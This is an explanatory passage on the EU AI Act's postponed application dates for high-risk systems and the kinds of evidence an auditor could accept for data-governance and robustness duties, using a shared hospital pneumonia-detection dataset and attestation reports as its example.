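The EU originally planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them. Articles 10 and 15 now apply:

- from **2 December 2027** to systems that are high-risk because of their use;
- from **2 August 2028** to regulated products and their safety components, such as the pneumonia detector.

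According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both dates still stood on 20 November 2026 and are fixed regardless of when the technical standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another delay. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the regulation's preamble, this exemption applies to each type and model, so a company that sold one unit in July 2028 could go on selling identical ones. A provider that retrained its model on new scans would have to decide whether that was a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

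The European Commission can also limit parts of the AI Act, including Articles 10 and 15, for medical devices if other EU product law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

### What an auditor could accept

Before providers sell a system, the AI Act requires them to write technical documentation that demonstrates its compliance. They must keep this documentation for ten years and prove compliance if an authority asks. The list of what they must keep does not include the datasets. If a provider put a dataset's Merkle root in the documentation, an auditor could later check whether the provider's files were the ones documented.

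Neither the sheet nor Articles 10 and 15 prescribe a form of evidence. These are examples that would fit each duty:

| Duty | Suitable evidence | What an attestation report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Protect data during processing (sheet) | Attestation report, review of the attested program, physical security records | Most of the evidence |
| Detect tampering (sheet) | Signed hashes from the time of labelling, entries in a public log | Which file the program read |
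| Document origin (Article 10, sheet) | Signatures from capture, contracts, collection records | Usually nothing, unless an attested program collected the data |
| Manage labelling and cleaning (Article 10) | Dated instructions, signed training and cleaning records | That an agreed cleaning program ran |
| Minimise errors and gaps (Article 10) | Second readings of a random sample, comparison with a list of expected records | That automatic checks ran |
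| Be representative (Article 10) | Statistics on patients and machines, compared with the intended use | Statistics without revealing records |
| Counter poisoning (Article 15) | Access logs, filter tests, a response plan | That the host did not interfere with training |
| Achieve and declare accuracy (Article 15) | Results on independently confirmed cases | That a given model got this score on a given test set |

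An attestation report alone would not satisfy either article. It comes closest to meeting the sheet's fourth practice, which is voluntary, but the auditor would still need someone to have reviewed the measured program. Given TEE.fail, she should also ask who has physical access to the server.

The report is most useful where the hospitals want to keep their records private from one another. An auditor could accept an attested count of missing or duplicate scans without opening the pooled data. She would still need a radiologist to look at some scans to assess whether the duty to minimise errors had been met.

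Suppose the second readings put hospital B's error rate at 2.6%. Article 10 doesn't specify whether that is low enough. European standards bodies are late in supplying more detailed rules. A provider that followed those rules could presume that it complied with the act. In October 2026, the data-privacy consultant Andres Ojaver described the EU's preparations as far from complete, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Until the rules arrive, the hospitals would have to choose an acceptable error rate themselves and be ready to defend it.
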